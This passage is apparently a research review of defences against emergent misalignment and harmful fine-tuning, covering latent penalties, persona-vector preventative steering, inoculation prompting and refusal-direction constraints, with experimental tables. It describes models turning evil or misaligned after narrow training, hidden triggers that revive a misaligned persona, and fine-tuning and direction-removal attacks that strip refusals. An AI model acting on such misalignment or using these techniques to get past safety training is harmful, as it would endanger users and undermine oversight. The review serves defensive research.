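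Finally, they repeated the search on the model in which misalignment had returned and found new layer-20 latents that could steer misalignment. The new latents scored an average of 14 points, against 24 for the original set. The gap may be partly because this model was less misaligned to begin with, which left less to repair. When they trained again, penalising a larger set that included latents from the second search, misalignment stayed lower at every stage.

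That last result may reflect the size of the larger set, which had 100 latents, since bigger sets generally reduced misalignment more, whatever their source. Testing a set of 100 latents chosen only from the first misaligned model would show whether training had produced misalignment through the new latents.

### Spread-out values, or an incomplete block?

The activation patching shows how deep in the model the misalignment arises, but not how many directions carry it. Replacing the whole layer-20 state would remove either one missed direction or many small changes, so it can't distinguish a mechanism that the 20 latents only partly cover from values spread widely through the model.

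If the mechanism is compact, penalising enough of its latents should stop misalignment from returning however long training continues, whereas if it is spread out, penalising a larger set should only delay the return for longer. Penalising 100 latents reduced the returning misalignment but doesn't settle which is true. The sharp drop at 13 latents and the lower scores of the replacements mildly suggest that the mechanism is wider than 20 latents but still much narrower than the whole model.

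*Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* (2026) gives a reason why penalising a small set of features might not block all misalignment. Models can store features along overlapping directions, a property called superposition, so strengthening one feature also strengthens its neighbours. In several models, including Llama-3.1-8B, features tied to data that cause misalignment were closer to harmful features than features tied to other data were. Removing the training examples nearest to toxic features reduced misalignment by 34.5%. If harmful features have many close neighbours, an optimiser that can't strengthen 20 of them may produce much the same effect by strengthening the rest.

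*BLOCK-EM* also does not test whether the misalignment returned along the same directions that were penalised. A latent is normally zero until the activation passes a threshold, so a model could move some way along the latent's direction without penalty. Small movements along several of the 20 directions might add up to the old misalignment, in which case training would not have found a new route. Measuring the model's coordinates along those directions after the misalignment returned, on both the evaluation prompts and the financial ones, would show whether this had happened.

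A harder constraint might close such gaps. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that misalignment did not return in a second pass when it projected out the persona subspace completely. But that projection also eliminated the narrow bad advice, and the experiment used a different model, so the comparison doesn't show that projection works where a penalty fails.

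Drake and Eberstadt describe the persona as part of a "distributed solution" when the training data are openly harmful, and they expect removing it to be counterproductive in that case. *BLOCK-EM* is hard to reconcile with that expectation, because its penalty worked well for one pass over openly bad advice. The later return of misalignment fits the "distributed solution" description better, since training could evidently produce the behaviour in other ways.

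Even if misalignment kept returning, we would learn more about how a model can become misaligned than about where its good values are held. Fine-tuning on thousands of bad answers may build a malicious character from whatever features remain available, and the original model's good behaviour could still depend on something more compact.

### A penalty on one trait direction

A similar penalty on a single direction did worse than *BLOCK-EM*'s, which worked for the first pass of training. According to the persona-subspace study, *Persona Vectors* (Chen et al., 2025) penalised a trait direction during fine-tuning, but the model learned to represent the trait along other directions instead.

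The number of directions could explain the difference. In Llama, penalising only a few latents did little. A trait direction is also a single constraint, although it may combine what an autoencoder divides among many latents. The persona-subspace study attributes both failures to superposition, but notes that neither original paper claims this.

The two penalties also differ in other ways, and nobody has compared them under the same conditions. A fair test would train Llama-3.1-8B on the same financial advice for several passes, penalising one persona direction in one run and the 20 latents in another. A third run could project out the whole space the latents span. If misalignment returned at the same rate in all three, coverage of layer 20 would be a poor explanation for the failures. If it returned quickly with one direction, slowly with 20 latents and not at all with the projection, the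 case for a compact mechanism would be much stronger, provided the model still learned to give bad financial advice.

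## Adding the persona direction during training

A penalty discourages a model from moving along a direction, but the training data still reward bad answers, so training pushes the model to produce them in other ways. Preventative steering is meant to remove that pressure. Researchers add the unwanted direction to the model's activations during fine-tuning and stop when training ends. Because the added direction already makes the model behave badly during training, its weights need to change less to fit the bad examples.

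Chen and colleagues proposed the method in *Persona Vectors*, the paper whose penalty on a single trait direction failed.

### Extracting and adding the vector

Given a trait, such as evil or sycophancy, and a short description of it, a language model writes questions that might bring the trait out and system prompts that ask for the trait or its opposite. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of prompt, and a judge discards answers that don't fit their prompt. As with the earlier persona directions, the vector $v$ is the difference between the average activations over the two sets of answers. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), researchers then choose the layer where steering has the strongest effect. During training they replace the activation $h$ with $h+av$, where $a$ is the strength. The vector does not have length one,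 and some experiments add it at one layer and others at every layer, so a strength of 2 may have a much stronger or weaker effect in one study than in another.

Chen's group trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on datasets that made them more evil, more sycophantic or more likely to make things up. One dataset contained only wrong answers to maths problems, and training on it increased all three traits. Preventative steering, which adds the persona vector during training, limited these changes with little or no loss on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Subtracting the vector after training also reduced the traits but lowered MMLU scores.

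Chen's group ran a preliminary check of whether steering towards evil damages a model trained on good data. They added the evil vector while training on correct medical answers. The same strength of steering had eliminated evil answers in a model trained on medical mistakes. The steered model scored 72.3% on MMLU, compared with 68.8% for the model trained without steering and 72.4% before fine-tuning. Training reduced the rate of medical mistakes from 12% to 4% with or without steering.

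### Why adding and removing a direction can both work

Projection removes the persona component from the activations and preventative steering adds to it, yet both can reduce misalignment. Chen's group compared them in an appendix and suggested that projection acts as a weak form of preventative steering. The original model's activations have negative coordinates along the evil and sycophancy vectors, so setting those coordinates to zero raises them.

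Suppose the coordinate along the persona direction is −2 in the original model, and the bad training data are easiest to fit when later layers receive a value of 1. Ordinary training would raise the coordinate by 3. Projection sets it to 0, which provides 2 of those 3 units, and prevents the optimiser from adding the third along the same direction. Steering by 3 provides all of them. In either case the underlying coordinate can stay at −2, and the model returns to that value when the intervention stops.

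Projection and steering should have different effects if the original coordinate is positive, because projection would then move the activations away from the trait and could help only by blocking the gradient. They should also differ when the steering is very strong. Steering by 5 gives later layers a coordinate of 3, which is too high for the data, so the optimiser lowers the underlying coordinate from −2 to −4, leaving the finished model further from the trait than the original. Projection can't produce this effect because no gradient passes through the projected coordinate. The backfire that Drake and Eberstadt saw when they steered away from the persona would be the same compensation in the opposite direction.

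In an informal follow-up, Casademunt's group, which developed the projection method, separated its effect on the activations from its effect on the gradients. They removed the directions from the forward pass but let gradients through as if nothing had been removed. This worked almost as well as ordinary projection in one of their two models and had no effect in the other. They then tried steering by a constant based on the average amount that projection removes. Steering the way projection moves the activations helped in the first model, while steering the opposite way helped in the second.

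So projection may accidentally act as preventative steering in the first model, while in the second it seems to work by blocking gradients. Either explanation could account for Drake and Eberstadt's projection result in Qwen2.5-32B. Clamping the coordinate at its original value, the cleaner test suggested earlier, would help to distinguish them.

### What the vector does to the gradient

Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, tested the compensation idea in Qwen2.5-7B. Their training data were openly evil answers to ordinary questions, so the experiment concerns a trait that the data teach directly and not emergent misalignment. They added the evil vector at layer 20 and measured

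$$C=\cos\!\left(-\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial h},\,v\right),$$

which is positive when training pushes the activations towards evil and negative when it pushes them away. At the start of training, the average was 0.0122 without the vector and −0.0214 with it. A random vector of the same length did not reverse the push along the evil direction.

The finished models changed accordingly. With the steering off, their coordinate along the evil vector was 7.0 lower than the original model's, whereas ordinary training on the same data raised it by 5.7. Drake and Eberstadt have no such measurement to support their explanation of the backfire, although the researchers here steered towards the trait.

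To test whether such small cosines matter, Grant's group also altered the gradient directly, without changing the forward pass. After one epoch of training on the evil data, an undefended model scored 90.0 out of 100 for evil. When they forced the gradient's component along the evil vector to push away from evil at every layer, the score was 0.5. Forcing it towards evil produced a score of 97.7 even on harmless data, but also made the model much less coherent. The same changes along a random direction had almost no effect.

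Removing the component barely helped, with a score of 89.6. The model could therefore become evil without any direct push along the persona vector, presumably because changes in other directions eventually had the same effect. This fits the persona-subspace study, in which filtering weight gradients failed to prevent misalignment. The results suggest that blocking a direction is less effective than training in a way that favours movement in the opposite direction.

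Adding the vector during training made the evil answers easier to predict only at low strengths. The average loss was lowest at a strength of 0.75, and at 2 it was 3.97, compared with 3.70 without steering. But the finished model's evil score kept falling as the strength rose, from 63.3 at a strength of 1 to 33.3 at 2 and 2.8 at 9. This complicates the usual explanation, which is that the vector accounts for the bad behaviour in the data, so the weights don't need to change to fit it. If that were the full explanation, the answers should have been easier to predict at the higher strengths too.

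Grant and colleagues connect the loss to the gradient with the chain rule:

$$\frac{d\mathcal L}{da}=\sum_t\Big\langle\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial h_t},\,v\Big\rangle.$$

As the strength of the added vector increases, the loss falls until the summed push along $v$ switches from towards the trait to away from it. Beyond that point, the vector adds more of the trait than is needed to fit the training data, so training pushes the model away from the trait.

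Overshooting also explains how preventative steering can reduce a trait the model already has. Grant's group further trained a model that was already strongly evil on evil data. Its evil score ended 61 points lower with preventative steering than without it.

A random vector is a better control here than in the projection experiments, because adding one disturbs the model about as much as adding the evil vector does. In Grant's experiments, the two vectors raised the loss by similar amounts, but the model trained with the random vector kept 98% of the undefended model's evil score. The model trained with a sycophancy vector of the same length kept 95%.

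### Independent tests on narrow fine-tuning

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested preventative steering on emergent misalignment itself. They trained two Qwen2.5 models with rank-32 LoRA on insecure code and on subtly bad legal, medical and security advice. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions and to held-out questions like those in the training data.

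| Model and data | General, undefended | General, steered | Narrow, undefended | Narrow, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, code | 4.0 | 0.1 | 51.6 | 51.3 |
| 7B, legal | 25.3 | 1.0 | 22.7 | 3.9 |
| 7B, medical | 19.8 | 0.2 | 51.7 | 29.7 |
| 7B, security | 26.3 | 1.8 | 16.8 | 6.2 |
| 32B, code | 4.2 | 0.0 | 56.7 | 46.3 |
| 32B, legal | 40.8 | 0.6 | 31.3 | 0.9 |
| 32B, medical | 35.4 | 0.4 | 64.3 | 3.2 |
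| 32B, security | 40.8 | 1.2 | 25.3 | 2.1 |

Steering prevented nearly all the emergent misalignment in every case, but it preserved the narrow behaviour only for code. The 32B model trained on bad medical advice rarely gave any. An evil adviser would give bad medical advice, so the vector may supply both the narrow and the broad behaviour, leaving the weights to learn neither. As in the persona-subspace study, the same alignment score measures both narrow and broad answers, so the narrow results are hard to interpret. Each result also comes from a single run.

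For API providers, the practical question is whether steering is better than simpler defences. Kaczér's group compared it with four:

- the KL penalty on changed predictions that *BLOCK-EM* also tried;
- a feature-distance penalty, which discourages any change in the residual stream at every fifth layer;
- ordinary helpful examples mixed into the training data, equal to 5% of the original number;
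- inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction to behave badly to each training example and removes it after training.

They also tried choosing the helpful examples more carefully. They excluded refusals and picked the examples with the highest ratio of several misaligned models' average loss to an aligned model's loss.

The first two columns of results below are averages over the four datasets for the 7B model. The third is accuracy on a synthetic algebra task in which the operators have changed meanings, and the last is a 3B model's accuracy on school maths after reinforcement learning.

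| Defence | General misalignment | Narrow misalignment | Changed operators | Maths after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 37.7% | 90.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 0.0% | 87.7% |
| Feature-distance penalty | 18.8% | 36.0% | 37.7% | not given |
| Preventative steering | 0.8% | 22.8% | 39.2% | 38.3% |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5% | 34.6% | 38.4% | 91.0% |
| Random helpful examples | 2.2% | 35.5% | 38.2% | 91.3% |
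| Selected helpful examples | 1.0% | 36.3% | 38.5% | not given |

The KL penalty stopped the model from learning the changed operators because it discourages every large change in behaviour, harmful or not. But it didn't hurt learning on a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese. The model scored 44.6% with the penalty, 41.6% with ordinary fine-tuning and 48.8% with preventative steering.

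Kaczér and colleagues prefer selected helpful examples because they prevented most emergent misalignment and still let the model learn the narrow task. In the 32B model, however, misalignment after medical training was 7.9% with the selected examples and 0.4% with the steering vector. A provider who also wants to keep the customer's model from giving bad medical advice might reasonably prefer steering.

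### What steering costs in other learning

Adding the evil vector failed most clearly in reinforcement learning. The 3B model answered 66.3% of the maths problems correctly before training and 90.7% after ordinary reinforcement learning, but only 38.3% after training with the evil vector at a strength of 5. With a weaker vector, it scored 66.0% after training. Supervised training data already contains the correct answers, but in reinforcement learning the model has to produce them itself. It almost never did so with the evil vector on, so there was probably little correct behaviour to reward.

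Chen's group trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 facts about events after its original training data ended, using 20 question-and-answer versions of each. They expected this to increase hallucination, because neither new facts nor invented ones appear in the earlier data. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the facts from about 6% to 93%. Adding the hallucination vector during training kept hallucination at its original level, and accuracy reached 79%. Subtracting the vector after training, strongly enough to bring hallucination down to the same level, reduced accuracy to 37%.

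Steering during training hardly changed MMLU scores, so a general knowledge test would not have shown the loss of new facts. During training on harmless medical data, steering also reduced sycophancy and hallucination from their ordinary levels to about zero, which fits Grant's evidence that the method can push a trait below its starting point.

Grant and colleagues tested for a subtler side effect by writing every evil training answer in capital letters. A perfectly selective defence would let the model learn the capitals but not the evil. Without a defence, 99.4% of the model's text on held-out questions was in capitals. Adding the vector at the strength used in most of their experiments reduced this to 50.8%, and stronger steering that prevented nearly all the evil also blocked the capitals. Kaczér's benign tasks contained nothing evil, so steering may interfere most with whatever a model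 learns from the same examples as the bad trait, which would include many narrow tasks.

### Inoculation prompting works differently

Inoculation prompting resembles adding the persona vector, but it uses a written prompt. Kaczér's group, for example, trained with the system prompt "You are an evil, malicious assistant." Grant and colleagues found that inoculation prompting changed training differently from the vector. They drew each prompt from a set of three and chose the vector's strength so that both defences interfered about equally with learning to write in capital letters.

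The prompts made the evil answers easier to predict, reducing the average loss from 3.70 to 3.36. They also brought the gradient along the evil vector close to zero (0.0023) without reversing it. After training, the model's coordinate along that vector was slightly higher than in the original model.

Removing the gradient component along the vector weakened preventative steering, raising the evil score from 23.6 to 43.2. It made no difference to inoculation, which therefore doesn't depend on that component. Inoculation was also much less effective than steering at reducing a trait the model already had. In a moderately evil model, inoculation with a single fixed prompt left the evil score about 5 points lower than training with no defense did, while steering left it 28 points lower.

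Neither method is better in every model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the evil score was 0.9 with inoculation and 55.8 with steering. For hallucination in Qwen2.5-7B, the vector strongly reversed the gradient but reduced the trait score only from 99.3 to 86.0, so the size of the gradient shift is a poor guide to how well a defence will work.

### Misalignment that returns under a trigger

Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculation can also leave misalignment that appears only with certain prompts. They inoculated GPT-4.1 while training it on insecure code, and later gave it harmless system prompts, such as one asking for a direct, honest assistant. The prompts drew misaligned answers from this model, but not from the original model or one trained on secure code.

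The effect was stronger in an experiment that trained a model on 90 questions whose answers matched Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the training format. Inoculating the model by including the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training almost eliminated this in most runs. But using the same prompt at test time raised the rate to nearly 100%, and a prompt telling the model never to adopt unexpected characters also brought the persona back in many answers.

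The model seems to have learned the bad behaviour and tied it to the prompt loosely enough that similar wording can trigger it. This fits Grant's finding that inoculation worked better with one fixed prompt than with several, since a fixed prompt is an easier cue to learn. The problem is smaller when the model trains on its own answers. Dubiński's group trained GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, then tested it with the inoculation prompt restored. Misalignment was 11.6% when GPT-4.1 had written the training answers and 21.6% when another model had.

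Mixing in good data had the same weakness in their insecure-code experiment. The trigger can be a topic as well as a format. When 20% of GPT-4o's training examples were poisonous fish recipes and the rest were safe recipes without fish, it gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when it was asked what to do when bored on a fishing trip. Kaczér's main results come from eight standard questions in three formats, so they don't rule out this kind of misalignment with any of the defences.

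Dubiński's group did not test preventative steering, but a vector could also act as a cue, so that the model learns to be evil only when the vector is present. If any cue would do, though, a random vector should have protected Grant's model, and it did not. Grant's group found that most of the evil remaining after either defence disappeared when they changed the system prompt from the one used in training, so the remaining misalignment depends partly on context. A more direct test would add the evil vector at the same strength to both the trained model and the original. If the trained model became much more evil than the original, training had probably tied the behaviour to the vector.

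### Effects on refusal

None of these experiments adds an evil persona vector while training a model on compliant answers to harmful requests and then counts refusals, though two other studies come close.

Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, measured refusals after preventative steering in models fine-tuned on sycophancy or hallucination data. Without steering, models trained on the hallucination data refused far less often than those trained on the sycophancy data, and complied with 61% to 91% of the requests in HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. Adding the hallucination vector during training prevented most of this loss of refusal.

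| Model | Harmful compliance, no steering | Harmful compliance, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% |

The vector preserved refusal much better than it prevented hallucination, which stayed at 70% or above in every model. This may be because the opposite of making something up is often declining to answer. The hallucination vector may therefore include a general willingness to answer, which the model would not need to learn if the vector supplied it during training. Tang and colleagues suggest only that persona vectors may be partly entangled with refusal.

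The protection was uneven. On XSTest, another set of unsafe prompts, compliance levelled off at 25–30% in the smaller Qwen model and 37–43% in the larger one. Steering with the sycophancy vector had small effects that differed between models and benchmarks. In Llama, it raised HarmBench compliance from 8.2% to 11.9%. Each result comes from a single run, and the study has no random-vector control. The hallucination result is therefore a good reason to look for overlap between a persona direction and refusal, but it does not yet prove that they overlap.

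Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Making Harmful Behaviors Unlearnable for Large Language Models*, used harmful requests but added a small LoRA module instead of a persona direction. They trained the module on 100 harmful examples so that it made Llama-2-7B-Chat comply with harmful requests. Then they froze the module and, with it switched on, fine-tuned the rest of the model on up to 1,000 other harmful examples. With the module switched off again, none of the model's answers to harmful test requests received the worst harmfulness rating, compared with 23% to 60% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same datasets.

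The protected model could still learn new facts. When Zhou and colleagues added questions about 100 invented people to the fine-tuning data, it answered all of them correctly and kept refusing harmful requests. The protection weakened when they fine-tuned at five times the learning rate they had used to train the module, but training a new module at the higher rate restored it.

This supports the earlier deduction that making a model comply before harmful training can protect its ability to refuse. The result is only weak evidence about whether compliance depends on a malicious persona, because the module could have learned any change that made the model comply. Replacing the module with an evil persona vector would test this, provided the vector made the harmful training answers easier to predict.

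## Holding the refusal direction in place during harmful fine-tuning

Zhou's module protected refusal by making the model comply before harmful training began. A more obvious defence is to stop training from changing whatever makes the model refuse. Researchers have tried holding one refusal direction in place, then a group of several, and then the model's output probabilities. All three reduced the loss of safety training. Using a penalty to hold one direction in place gave only partial protection when the training data included harmful examples.

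### How far the direction drifts

Du and colleagues measured how the refusal direction drifts by recalculating it during fine-tuning. They trained chat versions of Llama 2 (7B), Llama 3 (8B) and Qwen2 (7B) with rank-8 LoRA for ten passes through 6,659 worked reasoning problems and 10,000 Alpaca conversations, none of it chosen to be harmful. In the two Llama models, the direction tended to turn further in later layers. In Qwen2 it turned most in the middle layers, but it also drifted strongly in the layers near the output.

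The models also became much easier to attack. Du's group tested them with two sets of plain harmful requests and four kinds of jailbreak, and counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no stock refusal phrase. The average success rate rose from about 6% to 61% in Llama 2, from 6% to 71% in Llama 3, and from 19% to 69% in Qwen2.

The correlation between drift and damage doesn't show that one causes the other. The recalculated direction shifts whenever training changes how the model represents harmful or harmless requests, so the original direction could still control refusal after the recalculated one has shifted. Penalising movement along the original direction is a better test because it intervenes on the supposed cause.

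### What the projection constraint fixes

The penalty described earlier keeps the training answers' coordinates along the original refusal direction near their starting values, but it does not hold the direction itself in place. If the training data are harmless, the penalty never acts on a harmful request, so it can protect refusal only indirectly, by discouraging weight changes that would move ordinary answers along that direction.

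This reduced drift in all three models. Du and colleagues tried a light penalty throughout training, and a strong penalty for a few extra passes at the start, followed by fine-tuning without a penalty. They tested each version with and without 1,000 safety examples added to the data. The last column of the table shows a separate run in which they also added 100 harmful requests with compliant answers.

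| Average attack success | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2 | Llama 2, harmful examples added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 6.1% | 5.7% | 18.9% | 6.1% |
| No defence | 61.2% | 71.3% | 69.1% | 67.1% |
| Light penalty throughout | 28.8% | 62.7% | 36.3% | 56.0% |
| Strong penalty at the start | 20.5% | 37.9% | 33.5% | 39.8% |
| Safety examples only | 35.3% | not given | not given | 46.4% |
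| Safety examples, light penalty | 17.0% | 12.5% | 21.2% | 21.6% |
| Safety examples, strong penalty at the start | 12.9% | 9.2% | 17.6% | 15.2% |

The models still learned the harmless task. Llama 2's accuracy on held-out reasoning problems rose from 41.6% before fine-tuning to 66.0% after fine-tuning without a penalty, and to 66.2–67.0% with the penalties in the table. The results with harmful examples were similar, so these penalties did not work by preventing the model from learning in general.

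The penalties did much less to stop the model from learning to comply with plain harmful requests. A judge model scored the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. On AdvBench, a set of plain requests, the Llama 2 model trained with harmful examples scored 3.42 without a defence, 3.58 with the light penalty and 2.72 with the strong early penalty. Safety examples alone reduced the score to 1.68, and adding the strong early penalty reduced it only slightly further, to 1.58. So most of the protection on these requests came from the safety examples.

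The penalty helped much more against some jailbreaks than the average over all attacks suggests. On SAP30, which hides harmful requests in role-play, the score was 3.80 with safety examples alone and 1.08 with the strong early penalty added.

There are at least two possible reasons why the light penalty failed on plain requests. It may have been too weak to hold the coordinate, or the model may have learned to comply without moving the coordinate, as was possible in the earlier example where it was fixed. Du's group measured drift under the penalty only in the runs on harmless data, so the results don't distinguish between these explanations.

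Surprisingly, a strong penalty applied only at the start of training worked better than a light one applied throughout. The Llama models needed about four passes with the strong penalty and Qwen2 about sixteen, followed by the usual training without it. Du and colleagues suggest that refusal needs most protection at the start because the high loss then causes large updates. But they also report that the penalised passes barely improved performance on the task, so the models still had most of it to learn when the penalty ended, and learning it did relatively little damage. Continuing with a very light penalty made no consistent difference.

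Holding the direction at every layer worked better than holding it only at the last. In Llama 2, attack success was 28.8% with the light penalty on all layers and 48.3% with it on the last layer only. In Llama 3, attack success was 31.4% with a rival defence called SWAT, which shifts early learning into parts of the network that matter less for safety and doesn't use a refusal direction. This was better than either penalty achieved without safety examples. Drift along the direction may be one cause of the damage, but a defence doesn't have to target it directly to work.

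### Protecting several refusal directions

RefusalGuard, Asif and Amiri's method, protects a larger part of the activation space. They describe refusal as a cone containing every combination of several directions with non-negative weights. They calculate the cone from the original model and keep it fixed during training.

The small modules that RefusalGuard trains edit an activation $h$ at chosen layers by adding

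$$\Delta(h)=R^{\top}(Wh+b-Rh).$$

The matrix $R$ has only a few rows, so it extracts only a few coordinates of the activation. $Wh+b$ gives new values for those coordinates, and $R^{\top}$ maps the difference between the new and old values back into the full space. If the cone had only the direction $(1,0)$, the penalty before weighting would be 4 for an edit of $(2,1)$ and 0 for an edit of $(0,1)$.

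Because the model's own weights stay frozen, later layers can't bypass the constraint by changing how they respond to the refusal coordinate. But training can still edit those layers' activations or affect refusal through directions outside the subspace.

Asif and Amiri fine-tuned five models on 10 synthetic harmful examples and compared RefusalGuard with ordinary LoRA. The table shows the results on AdvBench, and its last two columns give the share of answers with the highest or nearly the highest harmfulness rating.

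| Model | Attack success, LoRA | Attack success, RefusalGuard | Most harmful answers, LoRA | Most harmful answers, RefusalGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 72.3% | 1.9% | 64.2% | 18.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.0% | 1.3% | 67.0% | 22.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 0.9% | 67.0% | 21.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.0% | 1.1% | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 71.0% | 0.8% | 68.0% | 20.0% |

The two measures are hard to reconcile. According to the paper, the defended Llama model refused 99% of the requests, yet 21% of its answers were among the most harmful. Some answers may have opened with a refusal and then complied, or one of the measures may be faulty. The defence helped a good deal on either measure, but attack success rates of about 1% probably make it look more effective than it was.

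RefusalGuard differs from LoRA in what it trains as well as in what it penalises, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. Asif and Amiri therefore trained the same kind of editing modules in Llama-3.1-8B with penalties of different strengths. Attack success was 41% without a penalty, 12% at a strength of 0.1 and 7% at 0.5, the same as the original model's rate in this test. Performance on useful tasks fell only from 78.1% to 74.9%. This is better evidence than the LoRA comparison that constraining the refusal subspace protects refusal.

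At a strength of 0.1, the penalty gave only partial protection. Attack success rose slowly from 7% to 12% over 1,000 training steps and was still rising at the end. As with the return of misalignment in *BLOCK-EM*, a longer run would be needed to tell whether the penalty prevents the damage or only slows it.

These experiments also tracked how harmful requests activated the directions in the cone. In the original model, four coordinates had nearly equal shares, between 0.24 and 0.26. After training without a penalty, the largest share was 0.46 and the smallest 0.14. With the penalty, the shares stayed between 0.22 and 0.30. Asif and Amiri think that a model relying mainly on one direction refuses less reliably. If so, preserving the average strength of refusal would not be enough, because training could still change how it is distributed across the directions.

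### Refusal after harmless arithmetic training

The same defence worked when the training data contained only school maths problems from GSM8K. The ranges below cover three sets of harmful requests.

| Model | Training | Attack success | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | LoRA | 39–46% | 78.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | RefusalGuard | 5–7% | 74.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LoRA | 34–39% | 81.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RefusalGuard | 3.5–5% | 79.3% |

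With RefusalGuard, the models scored slightly lower on the maths but kept far more of their refusals. Llama showed much the same result when trained on medical questions or general instructions, losing about two percentage points of accuracy on each task.

After the 10 harmful examples, however, the defended Llama model scored 67.0% on GSM8K and the LoRA model 76.0%. For Gemma-2-9B, the scores were 60.4% and 70.5%. The harmful examples had nothing to do with arithmetic, so a defence that affected only refusal should not have produced such a gap. The editing modules, which LoRA doesn't use, may account for some of the gap.

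### Recognising harm without refusing

In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models still recognise harmful requests after they stop refusing them. They fine-tuned three models on 300 harmful requests with compliant answers, then trained simple classifiers on each layer's activations to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

In the later layers, the classifiers separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, with an AUC above 0.97, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The results were nearly the same before and after fine-tuning, yet the fine-tuned models complied with 97% to 98% of a set of harmful cyber-related requests. A direction that separates the two kinds of request could therefore survive fine-tuning almost intact even when the model rarely refuses the harmful ones. This doesn't prove that the original direction survived,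 because Tian and colleagues trained separate classifiers for each model, and the information may have moved to a different direction.

Tian's group found that training a coding model on general harmful requests made it more willing to write malicious code than training it on malicious code did. After the general training, the model complied with 92% to 98% of the harmful coding requests in three tests. This would make sense if the model used much the same refusal mechanism for every subject, although the datasets also differed in other ways.

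A model that starts to refuse may still go on to give harmful content. After training Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on malicious code, Tian and colleagues grouped 110 harmful requests by the model's probability of opening with a refusal. This probability was above 0.9 for 32 requests, and in 22 of those cases the model began to refuse and then gave harmful content. An evaluation that only looks for refusal phrases would count these answers as safe. Such answers could explain why RefusalGuard's two measures conflict.

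### SafeHold constrains outputs

SafeHold, the defence that Tian and colleagues propose, does not hold a direction in place. It adds two terms to the ordinary loss on the customer's data:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{data}}+0.6\,\mathcal L_{\text{anchor}}+\mathcal L_{\text{refusal}}.$$

Both terms use the same eight harmful requests, which the provider chooses before training. The anchor term measures how far the model's probabilities for the first token of its answer have moved from the original model's. The refusal term trains the model to produce a complete stock refusal to each request. The model can use any directions to produce these outputs, so SafeHold's success gives little evidence about where refusal is stored.

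The researchers tested it on five models, fine-tuning each with LoRA for two passes through 300 harmful examples. They averaged the results over the models and three sets of harmful coding requests.

| Training | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Original models | 52.0% |
| No defence | 95.1% |
| Anchor term only | 71.9% |
| Anchor term and first refusal token | 61.7% |
| Complete refusals only | 43.3% |
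| SafeHold | 23.1% |

Anchoring the first token is the part of SafeHold most like holding refusal in place, and it was the least effective. Increasing the anchor weight did not reliably help. In Llama-3.1-8B, average attack success was 76.7% at a weight of 0.6, 47.2% at 1.5 and 92.4% at 3. Training on complete refusals alone worked better than anchoring alone, and combining the two worked best.

The defended models complied less often than the original models, so SafeHold must have taught them to refuse some requests they had answered before. Each weight update used one harmful example from the customer and all eight of the provider's refusals. This may be why attack success fell from 36.3% after one pass to 23.1% after two, even though the second pass repeated every harmful example.

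All the customer's data were harmful, so the experiment could not test whether a model would learn a legitimate task from the same data. The model trained with SafeHold did keep its coding ability. Its average score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, was 48.4%, compared with 42.0% before fine-tuning and 38.2% after undefended training.

The undefended models refused 59% of the harmless questions in XSTest, although they complied with 95% of the harmful coding requests. The original models refused only 4% of the same harmless questions. If harmful fine-tuning only lowered one refusal coordinate, refusals should have fallen in both tests. Training may instead have disrupted the link between harmfulness and refusal, though it would be worth checking the answers by hand before relying on this.

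### Learning to refuse without the direction

DeepRefusal is the method mentioned earlier in which Xie and colleagues remove the refusal direction at random layers and tokens while training a model to refuse:

$$h'=h-Q_l M_{l,t}\,\hat r(\hat r^{\top}h).$$

Here $Q_l$ is 1 if the method selects layer $l$, and $M_{l,t}$ is 1 if it selects token $t$ in that layer; otherwise they are 0. Each equals 1 with probability $p$. If $p$ were 0.5, the method would remove the direction at about a quarter of the layer-token positions in each training example.

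Removing the refusal direction imitates the effect of jailbreak prompts, which lower the model's activation along that direction, without requiring a collection of jailbreaks. The training data also include examples where the first 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer are already written and the model has to refuse from there. This teaches the model to refuse even after it has started to comply, whereas ordinary safety training mostly affects the first few words of a response.

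Xie and colleagues report that the method reduced attack success by about 95% across four model families and six kinds of attack, with little loss of general ability. One of the attacks was removing the refusal direction. So although removing one direction disables refusal in many ordinary chat models, a model can learn to refuse without it. The dependence on that direction seems to result from how developers usually train these models.

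This could mean that DeepRefusal spreads refusal over many directions, or that training replaced the original direction with another one. A good test would calculate a new refusal direction in the trained model and remove it throughout. If the model still refused, refusal would no longer depend on any single direction that this method can find.

The result also suggests a weakness in defences that clamp the direction. If training can produce refusals without the usual direction, it can probably also produce compliance without moving along it. RefusalGuard's larger subspace and frozen weights make this harder, which may be partly why it did better than a penalty on a single direction, though the models and data also differed.

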